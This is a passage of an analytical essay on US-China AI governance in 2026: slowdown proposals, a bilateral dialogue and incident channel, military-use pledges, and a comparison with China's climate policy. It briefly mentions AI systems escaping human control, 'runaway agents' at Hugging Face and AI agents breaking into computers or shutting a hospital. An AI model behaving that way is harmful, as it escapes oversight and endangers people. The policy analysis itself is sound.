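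Chinese laboratories would lose more, because DeepSeek and Moonshot say they aim to build artificial general intelligence, and some of their competitors talk about recursive self-improvement when reporting earnings. Leaders who worry about dependence on the United States would also find it hard to accept a fixed second place, even if the economy did well in the meantime.

Schaefer thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that China's progress is the problem. This explains how Chen Yixin could warn about AI's dangers and recommend more Chinese research in the same essay. He mostly blamed foreigners and careless users, and if American models are the threat, slowing Chinese ones removes a defence.

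This reading fits the security ministry and the state newspapers better than it fits the technical officials. Neither the third governance framework nor the *Qiushi* essay treats loss of control as a foreign problem. An official who accepts that any advanced model might escape control cannot logically exempt Chinese models, but no official has yet concluded that China should train its own more slowly.

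Washington's position has the same gap. In an interview on 20 November, reported in *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models, which he called dangerous, and that America's best defence was for its own laboratories to stay at the frontier. Chen makes the same argument with the countries reversed. Thompson says he often hears the argument in the United States that America must slow down but can't unless China does, and that China won't, so America can't. The claim that China won't is a guess, because nobody has proposed a slowdown to Beijing on acceptable terms.

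Sheehan accepts that the two countries face a real prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. But he doubts that the stakes are as high as some American officials claim. Bessent has said that losing AI to China would mean the end, because a China with superintelligence could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities. Sheehan finds that nuclear specialists struggle to believe this. If they are right, being six months behind would be unpleasant but survivable for either country, and a slowdown would require less trust.

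### What the two governments accepted

Two weeks after the exchange over pacing, Xi made a state visit to Washington. Trump said beforehand that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. Xi instead said, according to Global Times' *Xi says China, US have more reasons to cooperate than compete in* (2026), that the two countries should use their respective strengths in AI rather than guard against each other, work together against its misuse, and keep it under human control.

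The visit ended on 25 September with the two governments agreeing to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions, which agree on the substance but use different names for the technology. The White House writes "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for all AI, and China's State Council writes "AI". Trump said Xi seemed to like his term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording".

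Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Guo welcomed the dialogue and that Bessent said future talks could cover uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Guo added that the UN should have the central role in global rules. That would suit China, which has many supporters there, and would also slow agreement.

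The United States and China still have to decide what counts as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to tell each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says anything that affects the control of nuclear weapons should go quickly to the two countries' leaders.

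Neither country would have to give up any development to use the channel, so the doctrine can accommodate it easily. If a Chinese AI agent accidentally shut down an American hospital, a quick explanation through the channel might prevent retaliation. But it would help only after something had gone wrong, and each side would have to volunteer embarrassing news to its main rival. Schaefer thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's policy on open-weight models, but based on its handling of COVID-19, she expects Beijing to close itself off rather than share what had happened. Triolo adds that the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

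On 19 November Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Trump said they had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He said he would oppose regulation that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

The Chinese account was more general. Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported Xi as saying that the countries should work together to prevent AI's security risks and keep it under human control. The military pledge resembles one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. According to Bessent, the new version covers all major military operations. That is a considerable extension, but it restricts how armed forces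 use AI and does not limit what companies can train.

Competition over chips continued throughout. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese readout nonetheless included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. Bessent saw no contradiction in this because he regards the race and the rule on military use as very different matters.

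The US government had softened its position a little by then. In late September Trump had signed an accord with the heads of the biggest technology companies, covering internal monitoring, outside audits and board safety committees. 1news.az's *Trump calls for keeping an eye on AI* quotes him telling a rally in October that superintelligence can become "too 'super'" and needs watching. Trump was now asking for safety measures that would not disturb growth, so his position looks rather like the Chinese one.

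Some Americans hope to use the dialogue for more. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the two governments to discuss pacing in it. IFP recommends using it to draft joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Those preparations would not commit either government to a slowdown, but neither could trust one without verification. Amodei also welcomed the incident channel. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he still wants coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", and he rejects a full pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Chinese officials who disliked his terms in September would find these no better.

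### How much China's past statements promise

MIRI published a collection of Chinese statements in April 2026 to show that China has long been willing to coordinate on AI. Some of the statements are stronger than foreigners might expect. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in 2025 that reckless competition between countries would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores.

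The collection supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. Most of its eleven entries are about dialogue, shared rules or the role of the UN. One records an actual limit, the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. Only one, Zeng's signing of the pause letter as a scientist, concerns the pace of development. Zhang's stop button would let people switch off a system that misbehaves, but a country could have one and still build stronger systems as fast as it could. Ding, on the same visit to Davos, compared safety to a brake that lets a driver go faster.

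Xiao Qian's example shows that someone who calls for cooperation may not support a particular plan for it. MIRI cites her April 2025 article, which argued for trust and cooperation between the two countries to address AI's existential risks. Seventeen months later, she was among Amodei's critics. This does not mean she changed her mind, because someone can want cooperation and still think his offer was designed to help Anthropic.

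The autumn agreements support MIRI's basic point. China wanted to talk, and it accepted a channel for the kind of accident that safety researchers fear. MIRI's evidence therefore suggests that China will join talks, endorse human control and perhaps accept limits on particular uses. It is much less informative about whether China would accept a limit on training.

### The comparison with climate policy

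Kyle Chan (2026) argues in *How China became climate-pilled* that China acts on a global risk once its leaders see it as a domestic priority instead of a foreign demand.

China helped to found the UN's climate science panel in 1988 but resisted binding limits on emissions for years. It was short of electricity, with peak demand often exceeding supply by 10 to 20 per cent. Some Chinese commentators described climate policy as a "low-carbon conspiracy" to hold their country back. Twelve government agencies then spent four years studying how a warmer climate would affect China itself, and reported in 2006 that warming was already threatening ecosystems and food supplies. In 2011 the government made clean technology central to its five-year plan, and talk of a conspiracy stopped, possibly partly because of censorship.

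Chinese objections to slowing AI in 2026 closely resemble China's earlier arguments about climate change. *Global Times* portrays calls for a slowdown as a plot to contain China, and other Chinese critics say that the leading country should bear the burden, as China said of the countries that had industrialised first. The drafters of the 2026 AI framework also called innovation the "foremost priority" (第一要务), the same phrase Hu Jintao used in 2007 for economic development and better livelihoods in developing countries.

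Hu spoke a year after the climate study appeared. China knew that the danger was real and domestic, but it did not accept limits straight away. The first measure it accepted on a large scale was a programme of investment.

China's clean technology programme had benefits that a slowdown in AI would lack. China imports more oil and gas than any other country, so electric cars and solar panels made it less dependent on foreign energy. It also came to make most of the world's supply of both. In the doctrine's terms, clean technology served development and security at once. A company that waits six months before training its next model gets no new product from the delay, and China becomes no less dependent on foreign chips.

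Chan anticipates part of this objection. He says that if China cared only about energy security, it would not be working so hard to move away from coal, which it has in abundance, or to cut emissions from steel, aluminium and cement. This is his best evidence, because those policies impose costs on existing industries. But cleaner air gave officials another reason to burn less coal, and they could replace it with wind and solar power. If China limited frontier models, it would have no comparable substitute ready.

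The closer parallel to clean technology is the AI safety industry, which includes testing, monitoring, secure hardware, and tools for checking whether a data centre is training a forbidden model. China could build companies around these and sell their products abroad. If Chan is right about how Chinese leaders change their minds, they should be much quicker to fund this industry than to slow AI development. Some of the same tools would also make a later slowdown easier to verify.

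Competition also works differently in the two cases. A country that builds solar farms keeps the electricity even if its rivals burn coal, but one that slows its AI research alone loses ground and gets only part of the benefit, since a rival's system could still cause the disaster. Chan's account can explain how China might come to want a slowdown, but China would still need another country to slow down with it.

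Chan thinks Chinese leaders could act without believing that superintelligence is imminent, because cyberattacks, biological risks and runaway agents like those at Hugging Face would be reason enough. He advises letting them reach that view on their own terms, which is another reason to expect Zeng's argument in the *People's Daily* interview to influence them more than an American executive's essay.

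A national study of AI's dangers to China could come too late. China produced its own national climate assessment 18 years after the climate panel was founded, and took another five years to adopt a plan that acted on it. Amodei was worried about the next six to twelve months. He may be far too pessimistic, but even on a slower timetable, a four-year study that began at the end of 2026 would not report until the end of 2030, by which time AI Plus is supposed to have put intelligent devices and agents almost everywhere.
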